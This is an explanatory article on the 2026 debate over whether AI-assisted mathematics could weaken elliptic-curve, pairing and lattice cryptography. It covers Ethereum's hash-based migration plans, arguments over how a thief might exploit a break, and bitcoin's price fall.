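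A public-key system needs mathematical structure, which attackers can try to exploit. In factoring, for example, a yes-or-no question has a short proof whichever answer is correct. The factor 53 proves that 3,233 has a prime factor below 60, and the full factorization into the primes 53 and 61 proves that it has none below 50. Problems with this property are probably not among the hardest that computer scientists know. *Structure Versus Hardness Through the Obfuscation Lens* shows that one standard kind of argument, which uses an encryption system without looking inside it, cannot prove that public-key encryption has to rely on such problems. Less fragile public-key systems may therefore be possible, but nobody knows how to build one from unstructured scrambling alone.

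In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, depending on which problems turn out to be hard. Public-key encryption is possible in the world he called "Cryptomania" but not in "Minicrypt," where one-way functions still exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and they are enough for secret-key encryption and digital signatures. According to lecture notes from MIT, it is a famous open problem whether they are also enough for two strangers to agree on a key. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* reports that most cryptographers think we live in either Cryptomania or Minicrypt.

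Ralph Merkle found a partial answer as an undergraduate in the 1970s. His method lets strangers agree on a key using only scrambling, but an eavesdropper can find the key in at most about the square of the number of steps each user takes. If each user takes a million steps, the eavesdropper needs around a trillion, which a modern computer can easily perform.

Green's phrase could therefore describe losses of very different sizes. If RSA and elliptic curves were broken but lattices remained secure, users would face a hard, hurried migration to lattice-based schemes. If every known trapdoor problem were broken, the world would in practice be in Minicrypt, whether or not public-key cryptography is possible in theory. In July, Green named Minicrypt as one of the exceptions to his optimism.

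### Websites, messages and software updates without public keys

In that second case, websites would lose the method they use to start each secure connection. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) explains that browsers use public-key methods only at the start because those methods are slow. The ciphers that protect the rest of the connection would still work, but a browser visiting a shop for the first time would have no safe way to agree on a key with it. Mobile networks avoid this problem by putting a secret key in each SIM card and keeping a copy. A web built the same way would need a company or government to share a secret with every user and hand out keys for every connection, and that body could read all the traffic.

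Private messaging would suffer more, because end-to-end encryption is meant to keep the provider from reading messages. Two friends could meet, exchange a long random key between their phones and write to each other securely for years. A journalist and an anonymous source who had never met could not do this and would have to trust an intermediary.

Data that stays in one place would be much safer. *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* makes this point about quantum computers, and it applies equally here. Disk encryption on a phone would still work, but it would be hard to obtain keys and to check that software is genuine.

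Software updates could still be signed securely, because a signature scheme can be built from hash functions alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted one, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature, but that adds little to an update of several hundred megabytes. Timing the switch is harder. A laptop that checks updates with RSA needs one last RSA-signed update to install the new method, and that update has to arrive before attackers can forge RSA signatures. After that, the laptop couldn't distinguish a fake update from a genuine one, and its owner would need some other way to install genuine software.

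## Justin Drake and Vitalik Buterin on AI breaking wallet signatures

On 7 October Justin Drake wrote on X that it now made sense to prepare for a possible break of ECDSA ahead of Q-day, which in the worst case could come "in months not years". He meant that someone could recover a private key quickly, for example in a week, on existing hardware such as a large GPU cluster. *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) quotes most of the post, including Drake's request that the blockchain industry "calmly begin planning" for bunker mode. Within hours Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, replied that people should take the risk seriously but shouldn't scramble to move their coins. He also expected trouble for lattices, the main replacement for ECDSA signatures.

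Drake's definition of a break is strict. A paper that made Bitcoin's curve a thousand times easier to attack would astonish cryptographers, but it wouldn't count as a break because an attack would still be far from practical. The definition also covers more than ECDSA. Torpey points out that newer Bitcoin outputs, called Taproot outputs, use Schnorr signatures instead. Both schemes use key pairs on the same curve, so an attacker who could turn a public key into a private one could forge either kind of signature.

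### Drake's earlier warnings

Drake has worked at the Ethereum Foundation on increasing the network's capacity, on how its computers agree on new blocks and, more recently, on post-quantum security. In January 2026 he announced that the foundation had formed a post-quantum team under Thomas Coratger and had made the subject a top priority after years of quieter work. In March he co-authored a well-publicised Google Quantum AI paper on the threat from quantum computers.

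Wise criticized Drake for this record, writing on Protos that he had spent months warning about a "supposedly imminent" quantum threat and had now "escalated his rhetoric". The complaint has some merit. Drake had moved from warning about machines that nobody has yet built to warning about hardware that anyone with enough money can rent. A release that contained no attack on elliptic curves prompted the new warning, and Drake treated the absence as a possible sign that someone was holding results back. He also works for Ethereum, which competes with Bitcoin, and said he would push to speed up its move to new cryptography.

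None of this makes the new claim wrong, and the quantum work at least shows that Drake knew the systems he was writing about. Wise wrote that Drake viewed the AI breakthrough as "essentially inevitable", but nothing in the quoted parts of the post goes that far.

### A worst case is not a forecast

Drake said that, in the worst case, AI could break ECDSA within months, but he gave no probability or most likely date. When he used the phrase "base case" that day, he was talking about government secrecy.

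Edison's headline, *AI Could Break Bitcoin in Months. Cryptographers Are Taking the Threat Seriously*, leaves out the qualifier, although the article's summary states that Bitcoin faces "no confirmed threat". The word "could" keeps the headline from being false, but someone who reads only the headline will probably think Drake expects this to happen within months.

Drake advised a "controlled" migration that began with the largest holders, and he warned that a rushed one would do more harm than good. Take a hypothetical exchange that thinks there is a 2% chance of a break within a year. It has good reason to plan a move to safer addresses. But if moving everything over one weekend carried a 3% chance of losing the coins permanently, rushing would be more dangerous than the attack.

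EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security as Early as 2027* (2026) reported on 1 December that Drake now gave a more definite period of risk, 2027 to 2028, again for attacks run on ordinary computers. That period began a month after the report and ended more than two years after it, so it is consistent with the "months" mentioned in October but doesn't make them the most likely outcome.

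A day later, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reported that Drake measures the danger in bits of security, the unit cryptographers use. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work.

| Security | Steps an attack needs, roughly | Drake's estimate of who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3 × 10³⁸ | Nobody; this is about where he puts today's curves |
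| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | Nobody, including governments |
| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | Possibly a government |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | The owner of a large cluster of graphics processors |

The bottom row corresponds to the break he described in October. It would require cutting the computation needed for the best attack on Bitcoin's curve by a factor of about 300 quintillion. For comparison, the attack Claude found on HAWK roughly halved that scheme's security in bits, and the same proportional loss would take Bitcoin's curve from 128 bits to 64. But HAWK was a young lattice scheme and its weakness has no known counterpart in elliptic curves, so the comparison doesn't show how likely such a drop is.

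Drake also estimated that freely downloadable AI models trail unreleased ones by about nine months. If a laboratory found an attack and kept the method secret, networks would have roughly that long to change their signatures before outsiders using downloadable models could find it too. By that estimate, an attack found in a laboratory in early December 2026 could become widely available around September 2027, before the mid-2028 target for the upgrades that would protect Ethereum.

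### Why Drake trusts hash functions more than curves

Drake singled out ECDSA because elliptic curves have a rich algebraic structure, which might allow shortcuts nobody has found. Hash functions, by contrast, are designed to have as little structure as possible.

A simplified wallet that works with remainders on division by 101 shows what a shortcut looks like. The wallet adds together a secret number of 5s, where 5 is public, and the remainder of the sum is the public key. If the secret is 37, the sum is 185 and the public key is 84. A thief can find the secret without trying every possibility, because remainders can be divided as well as added. Multiplying by 81 undoes multiplying by 5, since 5 times 81 is 405, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying the public key by 81 gives 6,804, which leaves a remainder of 37, the secret. Real wallet software adds points on an elliptic curve in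 much the same way, but nobody knows a practical equivalent of the division step. Drake is concerned that the curve's structure might allow some other way to recover the secret.

In a good hash function, changing one letter of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in no pattern that anyone has learned to use.

In December Drake applied the argument to what he called algebraic cryptography, including elliptic curves, lattices and isogenies (the maps between curves used in the broken SIKE system). Among major targets, he put RSA first, ahead of systems that depend on discrete logarithms, including elliptic curves. That order fits the public record, since the known attacks on factoring are already more effective. The EconoTimes account of his remarks also mentions the GLV endomorphism, a feature of Bitcoin's curve that speeds up calculations and may increase its exposure.

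Yehuda Lindell, who heads cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, rejected the ranking, replying that hash functions have historically been "more broken than elliptic curves" and that Drake's preference was conjecture. Lindell is right about the history. Researchers have broken several widely used hash functions, including SHA-1, while in four decades nobody has published a fast classical attack on a well-chosen curve.

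But those breaks were collisions, meaning two inputs with the same output. A laptop can produce a collision in MD5, a hash function from 1991, in seconds, yet there is still no practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Designers can build hash-based signatures so that a forger would have to do something closer to this harder task. For signatures, the history of hash functions is therefore weaker evidence against Drake's view than Lindell suggests.

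Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the bitcoin custody firm AnchorWatch, raised a different objection by asking which part of the mathematics behind ECDSA was getting weaker. Drake's structural argument doesn't answer that. The argument, which was equally true in 1985, gives a reason to look for shortcuts in elliptic curves before hash functions, but it isn't evidence that a shortcut exists.

### Buterin's answer and his prediction about lattices

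"I don't recommend anyone scramble to move their funds to new wallets today," Buterin wrote. But he wanted developers to rely less on "potentially AI-vulnerable cryptography" and on systems that a quantum computer could break.

Buterin also put lattices in the new category, expecting them to "take serious hits" from two years of AI mathematics. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, lists two technologies that this would affect. They are ML-DSA, the American standard for lattice signatures, and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a service could add up salaries without being able to read them.

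Buterin's warning was less welcome to most organisations than Drake's. A bank worried about the security of its elliptic-curve cryptography could follow official advice and move to the lattice standards. But if Buterin was right, it might spend years on the move and then have to strengthen or replace the new system too.

How much damage he expected is less clear, since a "hit" could be anything from a loss of confidence to a working attack. Some of his later remarks suggest the milder end of that range. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), published on 7 December, he thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. He expects it to reduce their margin of safety, so that some systems will need longer keys and run more slowly. He also noted that an attack that needs fewer steps in theory can still be useless because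 each step is so complicated. This happens in matrix multiplication, one of the areas where he sees AI making progress. The methods with the best theoretical speed would save time only on matrices too large for any computer to hold.

His two years run until October 2028, so it is too early to judge the prediction. The lattice algorithm that Anthropic's AI found in November is a mild hit, since it damaged confidence but is impractical even on a large quantum computer. The joint announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December does not support the prediction. *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the companies said their findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

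### What Ethereum would replace with hashes

Ethereum eventually has to replace its elliptic-curve signatures because of Q-day, even if AI never breaks them. Lattice-based signatures are the obvious replacement because they are much smaller than hash-based ones. But a blockchain cannot switch signatures unless its users move their accounts, and if lattice-based signatures weakened soon afterwards, everyone would have to move again.

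Hash-based signatures don't add a new assumption, because Ethereum already relies on a hash function, Keccak. It uses Keccak to derive addresses from public keys and to link each block to the one before it, and ECDSA itself signs a hash of the payment. If Keccak failed badly, the network would be in serious trouble under any signature scheme. With hash-based signatures the network would depend only on hash functions, while lattice signatures would make it depend on lattices too. Buterin's prediction therefore supports the plan even if he turns out to be wrong about lattices, because the plan avoids a risk that he might be right about.

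Ethereum mostly needs signatures and proofs, and hash functions can supply both. Web browsers and messaging apps also need key agreement, so their designers can't rely on hash functions alone.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum's Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026), published on 19 October, reported that Buterin supported the hash-based approach but left room for lattices in the future. On 13 November a group called Ethlabs proposed making defences against quantum computers and AI Ethereum's main security priority for 2027. EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) reported the group's argument that defences designed only against quantum computers would address only part of the risk, because AI could also speed up the search for classical attacks.

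PQAI, the upgrade Drake described in December, would replace three systems. The first is ECDSA, which ordinary accounts use to approve payments. It would give way to signatures built from Keccak. The second is BLS signatures. Ethereum's validators, who deposit coins and vote on new blocks, use them to sign their votes. The third is KZG commitments, short values that fix the contents of large batches of data so that nobody can alter them later. A hash-based method would replace them, with computers checking random samples to make sure that all the data is available.

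BLS is the hardest of these to give up. Its algebra lets software combine thousands of validators' signatures into one short signature, which anybody can check in a single step. Hash-based signatures are large, and they can't be combined this way because they lack the algebraic structure that Drake distrusts. PQAI would instead use hash-only SNARKs, short proofs that a computer has carried out a long calculation correctly. One machine would check all the signatures and publish a proof that it had done so. SNARKs are complicated, and a mistake in the code could be as damaging as a mathematical attack. Drake said each implementation would be formally verified, meaning that a computer would check a proof that the program meets its specification.

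In early December, developers were aiming for an upgrade provisionally named I*, though they might move the work to an earlier one, Hegota. On 6 December, EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) described both the replacement for the validators' signatures and the deadline for the move as undecided.

### Closer positions by December

In October, Drake and Buterin both thought AI mathematics might weaken cryptography that had looked sound, and neither wanted a rush. They differed mainly on who should act first. Drake wanted exchanges and other large holders to start a migration. Buterin looked to developers, who could reduce the network's dependence on doubtful mathematics without asking anyone to move coins that week. Their timescales aren't directly comparable, because Drake's months were a worst case for elliptic curves and Buterin's two years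 were an expectation about lattices.

Drake and Buterin both sounded more urgent in December, after US agencies disclosed on the 2nd that AI companies had reported weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. In *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps amid fresh cryptography scares*, Baird (2026) wrote that Ethereum had entered "cryptographic war mode" and reported that Drake had called on the industry to prepare for all outcomes.

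On 6 December Buterin said that BLS12-381, the curve behind the validators' signatures, was "maybe within nation-state reach" and "no longer comfortably safe". On Drake's scale that would mean a fall to around 80 bits. This warning was about curves, whereas in October Buterin had stressed lattices. He said developers had spent the previous five weeks reworking the roadmap towards hashes, so that work would have begun about a month before the agencies' announcement. The Ethereum Foundation said it would speed up the transition even if that set back its other projects.

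Buterin had no published attack to cite. According to Torpey (2026), *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, he relied on word from informal networks of people who know about the attacks and who, he said, had been early and right before. Ian Miers, a cryptographer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Zcash, replied that this matched what he was hearing, but said his own information was third-hand. Miers's agreement adds little evidence because he and Buterin may have heard the same rumour from the same source.

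The same day, Drake gave a stronger warning about another curve, BN254, which Tornado Cash and other privacy services use to check withdrawals. "Assume it is cooked," he wrote, and said practical attacks were within reach of well-resourced adversaries. BN254 has extra structure that ordinary curves lack. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better method for a related problem, and specialists then cut their estimates of BN254's strength from 128 bits to about 100.

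Whether BN254's security had fallen much further is in dispute. Buterin put it at about 78 bits. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, traced that figure to CurveSmash, a public challenge site. The site had accepted none of the attacks submitted to it, and its scores ignored the enormous memory such an attack would need. Guillemet thought it legitimate to warn users, but complained that the foundation's warning about BN254 gave "no attack, no cost, no security level". Drake connected the warning with the AI companies' findings, but Torpey could find nothing public that clearly linked them.

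Neither curve is used to sign ordinary payments. Bitcoin doesn't use BN254, and Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Two months after Drake's post, nobody had publicly demonstrated the break he described, which would recover a wallet's private key in about a week.

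## Why cryptocurrencies might be hit before banks

Roberts wrote in Fortune that a flaw in public-key cryptography would threaten banks as well as blockchains, but that Bitcoin and Ethereum would probably be the prime targets. Most banks could reverse a hacker's payments, he reasoned, while nobody is supposed to be able to reverse a payment on a blockchain. Commentators disagreed about how a thief would use such a flaw. The talk show TBPN expected small, quiet thefts, in which case the public might not learn of the break for a long time. Chamath Palihapitiya, the investor who had said Bitcoin would eventually go to zero, expected a spectacular theft that the thief would then announce.

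### Reversible and final payments

A bank keeps its own record of who owns what. If a thief gets into a customer's online account and tries to send money elsewhere, the bank may block the payment because it looks unusual. If the money has already gone, the bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, or refund the customer and bear the loss itself. In an emergency, it can also shut its website and serve people at branches.

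Bitcoin has no equivalent of the bank's staff. Computers around the world check that the signature on a payment matches the public key and that nobody has already spent the coins. If so, they add the payment to the shared record, and after about an hour it is impractical to undo. A thief who had recovered the private key would produce a valid signature, so the software would accept the payment. In *Will Bitcoin inevitably go to zero?* (2026), an essay of 27 November, Palihapitiya accepted that most of the danger applies equally to banks and messaging apps, but he thought Bitcoin was the purest test of that danger because "nothing stands behind Bitcoin except the code that checks it".

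Someone who broke the cryptography protecting a bank's website could impersonate the bank or read its traffic, but would still have to get past payment limits and fraud checks to take any money. With Bitcoin, an attacker who could calculate a private key from its public key could spend the coins. Stone reported that the public keys for about 31% of all bitcoins are already visible.

Still, the contrast is less sharp than Roberts suggests. Banks routinely reverse card payments, but large transfers between banks are usually final, and getting the money back depends on finding it in time. In 2016 thieves sent fraudulent orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and moved $81 million to the Philippines, only a small part of which the bank has recovered. Reversal also works best when fraud is rare. A bank can investigate a few hundred disputed payments a day, but if it could no longer tell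 genuine instructions from forged ones, it would have to stop accepting either.

Even when a payment is final, the victim may be compensated. On 29 October a thief took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange froze $3 billion in assets and promised full compensation (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Binance Confirms $6.3B Security Breach, Freezes $3B in Assets*). Binance told EconoTimes that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October (*Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). In effect, it covered the loss as a bank would. People who keep bitcoins in their own wallets have no exchange to do this for them, so the comparison in Fortune fits them best.

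### A quiet thief and a loud one

Roberts credits TBPN with the argument that a thief would do better to steal quietly. If someone stole a huge number of bitcoins by forging signatures, other holders would realise that their coins were at risk and rush to sell. The stolen coins might be almost worthless before the thief could sell them. Smaller thefts would not affect the price, so the thief could keep stealing.

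This assumes that victims would blame something else. Many would, since people constantly lose coins to malicious software and fake websites. But an owner whose private key had never left a device in a safe would be less likely to do so, and a handful of such cases might make investigators suspicious.

TBPN's argument also works only if the thief can wait, which depends on how soon somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief can take $5 million a week unnoticed. If there is a 1% chance each week that someone else will reveal the flaw, the thief can expect to steal for about 100 weeks and take $500 million. At 10% a week, that falls to about ten weeks and $50 million. A single large theft that still brought in $200 million after a price collapse would be worse than stealing slowly in the first case and better in the second. Justin Drake estimates that outsiders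 could catch up with a laboratory in nine months, which would give a thief a reason to hurry.

Palihapitiya's thief would instead profit from a collapse in Bitcoin's price, even if the stolen coins became worthless. On the 21 October episode of the Moonshots podcast, which Stone quotes, he imagined someone using AI to break into "Satoshi's wallet", the coins of Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. The thief would "drain the wallet and then go short", before telling everyone. Going short means selling borrowed coins in the hope of buying them back for less. Someone who borrowed ten bitcoins and sold them at $82,000 each would receive $820,000. If the price then halved, buying them back would cost $410,000, leaving a profit of $410,000 before fees.

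The weak point is collecting the winnings. Somebody has to take the other side of a very large bet and pay up after the thief has confessed to the crime behind it. Large exchanges and brokers generally know who their customers are and can withhold a payout, so the thief would have to rely on the same kind of reversible, supervised finance that makes banks less attractive to rob. The price might well fall before the thief had placed the bet, too, because many people watch Nakamoto's coins, which have not moved for over fifteen years.

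Palihapitiya said he held bitcoin only indirectly, through shares in the investment company Digital Currency Group. By late November he was a little more careful. In his essay he mentioned that he had called crypto and Bitcoin "capped" on the podcast but left out his prediction of a hack, although the title was still a question about whether Bitcoin will go to zero.

If Palihapitiya is right about the thief's motives, the public would hear about a break within hours. On TBPN's account, the news might take months or years to come out, and the first sign might be a few unexplained losses from well-protected wallets. A period without a large theft therefore counts against Palihapitiya's scenario much more than against TBPN's.

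The Binance theft illustrates how quickly a large loss can become public. Binance said the incident began at 20:05 UTC on Thursday 29 October. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that the analysis firm TRM Labs had traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains by Saturday morning. The cause took longer to establish. ABC News' *Binance estimates security breach impact at $6.3 billion* (2026) reported on the Friday that the attacker might have used an engineer's compromised laptop. By 3 November EconoTimes was describing a months-long campaign involving a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process. The theft did not involve broken cryptography, but one that did might at first be mistaken for an ordinary intrusion.

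These intruders had secret access and still took billions at once. That is only weak evidence against TBPN, because Binance could have discovered and shut out the intruders at any time, whereas nobody can quickly shut out a thief who can derive private keys. The theft also gave other holders no reason to think their own keys were unsafe, and Bitcoin was still trading at around $80,000 on 4 November, six days later.

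### Who spoke for finance in October

Nearly all the people from finance cited in the October coverage came from cryptocurrency. Besides Drake and Buterin, Stone cites Lindell of Coinbase, Qureshi of Dragonfly, Lucien Bourdon of the wallet maker Trezor and Rafael Schultze-Kraft of the blockchain data company Glassnode. Green is the main exception. Neither Stone's article nor Fortune's quotes a bank or regulator. Roberts acknowledged the imbalance, writing that crypto people, "paranoid at the best of times", had led the debate and that the rest of finance had yet to recognise the threat.

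The people quoted knew the systems well, but most of them also had a financial stake in them. An exchange loses business if frightened customers leave, and a fund that invests in blockchains loses money if prices fall. The lack of quotations from banks is weak evidence about their preparations, which they may not have discussed in public.

By December, analysts at large financial firms had joined the discussion, but they were discussing bitcoin as an investment. On 4 December, Geoff Kendrick of Standard Chartered cut the bank's 2027 bitcoin forecast from $200,000 to $100,000, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). He argued that Bitcoin's decentralised governance, usually cited as a strength, makes upgrades harder to coordinate than on most other blockchains. The network's last upgrade took three years.

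Gautam Chhugani of the brokerage Bernstein was more hopeful. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that Chhugani called bitcoin's price "a prediction market" on whether researchers would upgrade the network before quantum computers arrived. He expected the community to act with more urgency than usual. Kendrick and Chhugani were judging how fast Bitcoin could change, and neither offered new evidence about whether anyone could break it.

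### Bitcoin's price from October to December

October prices bear out Roberts's observation that there was "barely a ripple". Bitcoin slipped below $82,000 two days after OpenAI's release, but dpa-AFX's *Bitcoin Slips Below $82k* (2026) attributed this to a bond sell-off and a jump in oil prices. From 9 to 21 October the price stayed between about $79,400 and $85,000, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Trades Between $79,400 and $85,000 in October* (2026). It approached $84,200 on 11 and 12 October, when the word "Mathpocalypse" appeared in Fortune. It dipped briefly below $80,000 on the 15th as technology shares weakened, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Rebounds Above $82,000 While Fed Rate Hike Odds Ease* (2026), and soon recovered.

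Bitcoin began to fall in November, dropping from around $80,000 on 4 November to around $60,000 at the start of December. This was about half of its total fall to the low of 5 December. US agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography only on 2 December, so their warning cannot have caused this first half.

Reporters offered several other causes. A photo caption in Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026) dates the downward trend from the Binance theft. Investors also withdrew a record $6.2 billion in November from spot bitcoin funds, which hold bitcoin for their customers, according to figures the commentator Mark Moss gave in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026).

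The wider sell-off in AI shares may have contributed, since investors cutting risk often sell cryptocurrencies as well as shares. But the evidence for a link is thin. EconoTimes linked bitcoin's brief dip in October to weaker technology shares, but neither Cabral's caption nor Moss's figures support that explanation for November.

Encryption fears were first reported as a cause of a fall in bitcoin's price at the end of the month. Rumours that Anthropic was about to publish research on quantum computing and encryption helped push bitcoin down to just under $58,000, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*. Bitcoin recovered about a day later, when Anthropic published its lattice algorithm and said the finding was not a real-world danger.

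The link is much stronger for 3 December, the day after the agencies' warning. Bitcoin fell as low as $50,926, and James Butterfill of the crypto investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security, as Inquisitr reported in *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) noted that stocks were flat that day and gold rose, so a general sell-off of risky assets or another fall in AI shares is an unlikely explanation. Outlets reported drops ranging from 8% to 13%, partly because they checked the price at different times.

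Borrowing made the fall steeper. A trader with $10,000 can borrow enough to hold $100,000 of bitcoin, but a 10% drop then wipes out the trader's own money. The exchange automatically sells the coins to recover its loan, which pushes the price down further and can trigger forced sales of other traders' coins. These forced sales came to more than $2.2 billion in 24 hours, according to Inquisitr. Moss thought that borrowing and a shortage of buyers had amplified the shock.

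On 4 December a rumour raised a fear closer to the one voiced in October. Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had proved P = BQP. That would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem a quantum computer can, including the ones that protect RSA and ECDSA. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied it, but Inquisitr reported that bitcoin kept falling after the denials. Early on 5 December it reached $40,906.74, its lowest since January 2024. Standard Chartered had cut its forecast the day before, and forced selling may have continued, so nobody can say how much of this drop was due to the rumour. By 6 December the price was back near $46,000.

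Several people thought the market had overreacted. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, wrote in a post quoted by Grigera Naón that the official warning was "a strategic call to arms" and that people should not cancel their evening and weekend plans. Butterfill, who had blamed encryption fears for the selling, also told clients that nobody had demonstrated an attack that compromised Bitcoin.

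Neither the crash nor October's calm is good evidence of whether anyone had broken the cryptography, but the crash does weaken one part of TBPN's argument. A thief who stole quietly to protect the price could still have lost half the coins' value in a month, even if nobody discovered the thefts, and so would have had good reason to sell quickly.

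## The reply that nothing has been weakened

Yehuda Lindell, who heads cryptography at Coinbase and is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, responded to Justin Drake's warning on 8 October. He had not meant to comment on it, thinking it "a really bad take", but did so as the post spread. He wrote that, to his understanding, there was "no evidence whatsoever pointing to a break of decades old hardness assumptions" such as the one behind elliptic curves, and called the idea "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Torpey notes that Lindell won the RSA Conference's mathematics award for 2026.

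Lindell was talking about a break, but Stone later reported him as saying there was no evidence that the mathematics had weakened, which is a stronger claim. In October the difference hardly mattered, because nobody could cite a result showing either a break or a weakening. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the wallet maker Trezor, said that no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA.

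### Why a better mathematician might find nothing

Lindell's main objection was that an AI proving difficult theorems does not show that problems people assume to be hard are easy. He wrote that inferring one from the other "has no logical basis whatsoever".

For example, the ancient Greeks proved that no fraction has a square of exactly 2, so even a mathematician a million times more capable than any human couldn't find one. If the elliptic-curve problem has no fast solution, a very capable AI won't find one either. But nobody has proved that a fast solution doesn't exist.

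Rob Hamilton of AnchorWatch argued that the recent breakthroughs answered defined questions and did not weaken hardness assumptions in general. He asked which open problems, other than the discrete logarithm problem and P versus NP, would break ECDSA if solved. The challenge is fair, and none of the famous results in OpenAI's release obviously solved such a problem. But before SIKE was broken in 2022, a specialist would have struggled to answer the same question about it, because the attack relied on a theorem that nobody had connected with its security.

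Lindell also said that a general break would enable attacks ranging from fake bank websites to malware signed as a genuine operating system. He called it "fear mongering" to raise such a prospect with no sign that the capability existed, though Drake's supporters might see the scale of the threat as a reason to speak up early. A false alarm can do damage because frightened people make mistakes with their money. Vitalik Buterin said that botched migrations had cost him more than hacks.

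Adam Back, a respected cryptographer who heads the Bitcoin company Blockstream, sided with the sceptics. He replied to a request for comment on Drake's post with the word "fud-burger" and gave no argument.

### "No evidence of a break" and "a break is unlikely"

A doctor who hasn't ordered a scan can truthfully tell a patient that there is no evidence of a tumour, but the patient learns very little from this. The statement is good news after a clear scan, because how reassuring it is depends on how likely the doctor was to find a tumour if there was one.

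Saying there is no evidence of a break describes what people have found so far, which is different from estimating that a break is unlikely. Human specialists have attacked elliptic curves for four decades, so the lack of evidence is a good reason to think that a break humans could find is unlikely. On 8 October it was a much weaker reason to think the same about attacks that only a new AI could find, because outsiders didn't know whether anyone had seriously searched for them.

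Lindell's sentence was therefore true, but it didn't settle the question Drake had raised. The lack of searching doesn't support Drake either, because it isn't evidence that there is something to find. Lindell also didn't say a break was impossible. He said people should not ignore the possibility that AI would make major progress in breaking codes, according to 胡 (2026) in *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily.

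### Qureshi's 5%

Haseeb Qureshi first called Drake's warning "a very sober call". On 8 October, a day after Drake's post, he published "Against Cryptographic Doomerism"; its title refers to Drake's warning. The essay also circulated in Chinese as *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式* (hosseeb, 2026), under the name he uses on X.

His position is consistent because he was separating the risk from the remedy. He writes that the doomers are right about the danger, since nobody can say the risk is zero, but wrong about what to do. He takes bunker mode to mean that each holder should save himself. A holder's coins are safe only while they stay in the bunker, and they will still become worthless if thieves are stealing and selling off everyone else's.

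That is a little unfair to Drake, who addressed the whole industry and said that leaving bunker mode would require new cryptography. Qureshi wanted something similar sooner, and proposed that every major blockchain prepare a backup signature system, built on hash functions, that could be switched on in an emergency. The backup would be an extra key for each user, although Fortune had described it as a copy of everyone's transactions.

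The essay's best-known number, 95%, also rests on an assumption. Qureshi says that nobody can know the probability of a fundamental flaw in public-key cryptography. He thinks it may be low, and assumes 5% for the sake of discussion, which leaves 95%. Roberts made this remainder read like a forecast by reporting in Fortune that Qureshi "posits" a 95% chance that "everything is totally fine". In the 95% of cases without a flaw, Qureshi expects that people will write blog posts and dither, nothing bad will happen, and AI will probably end up confirming that the cryptography was sound.

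He then argues that 95% is nowhere near good enough. No one would fully trust their money to a system with a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and cryptographers aim for a failure probability of around 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. This comparison mixes two kinds of risk. The 2⁻¹²⁸ figure is roughly an attacker's chance of succeeding by luck if the underlying problem is hard. It doesn't include the chance that the problem is easy, which nobody can calculate and which has always been far larger.

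Qureshi's next argument is stronger. Some people had told him that if ECDSA were broken, blockchains would be the least of society's worries. He answered that banks could recover by checking their customers' identities again and moving to new cryptographic standards. But a blockchain identifies an owner only by a key, so once anyone can calculate anyone's key, no one can prove who owned what.

So he wanted insurance, and he wanted people to rehearse. He recalled Cold War civil defence drills. Hiding under a desk would not have stopped a nuclear bomb, but taking part made the danger real to people and, he believes, turned politics towards avoiding war. The analogy supports his case for frank public warnings more than his case for any particular safeguard.

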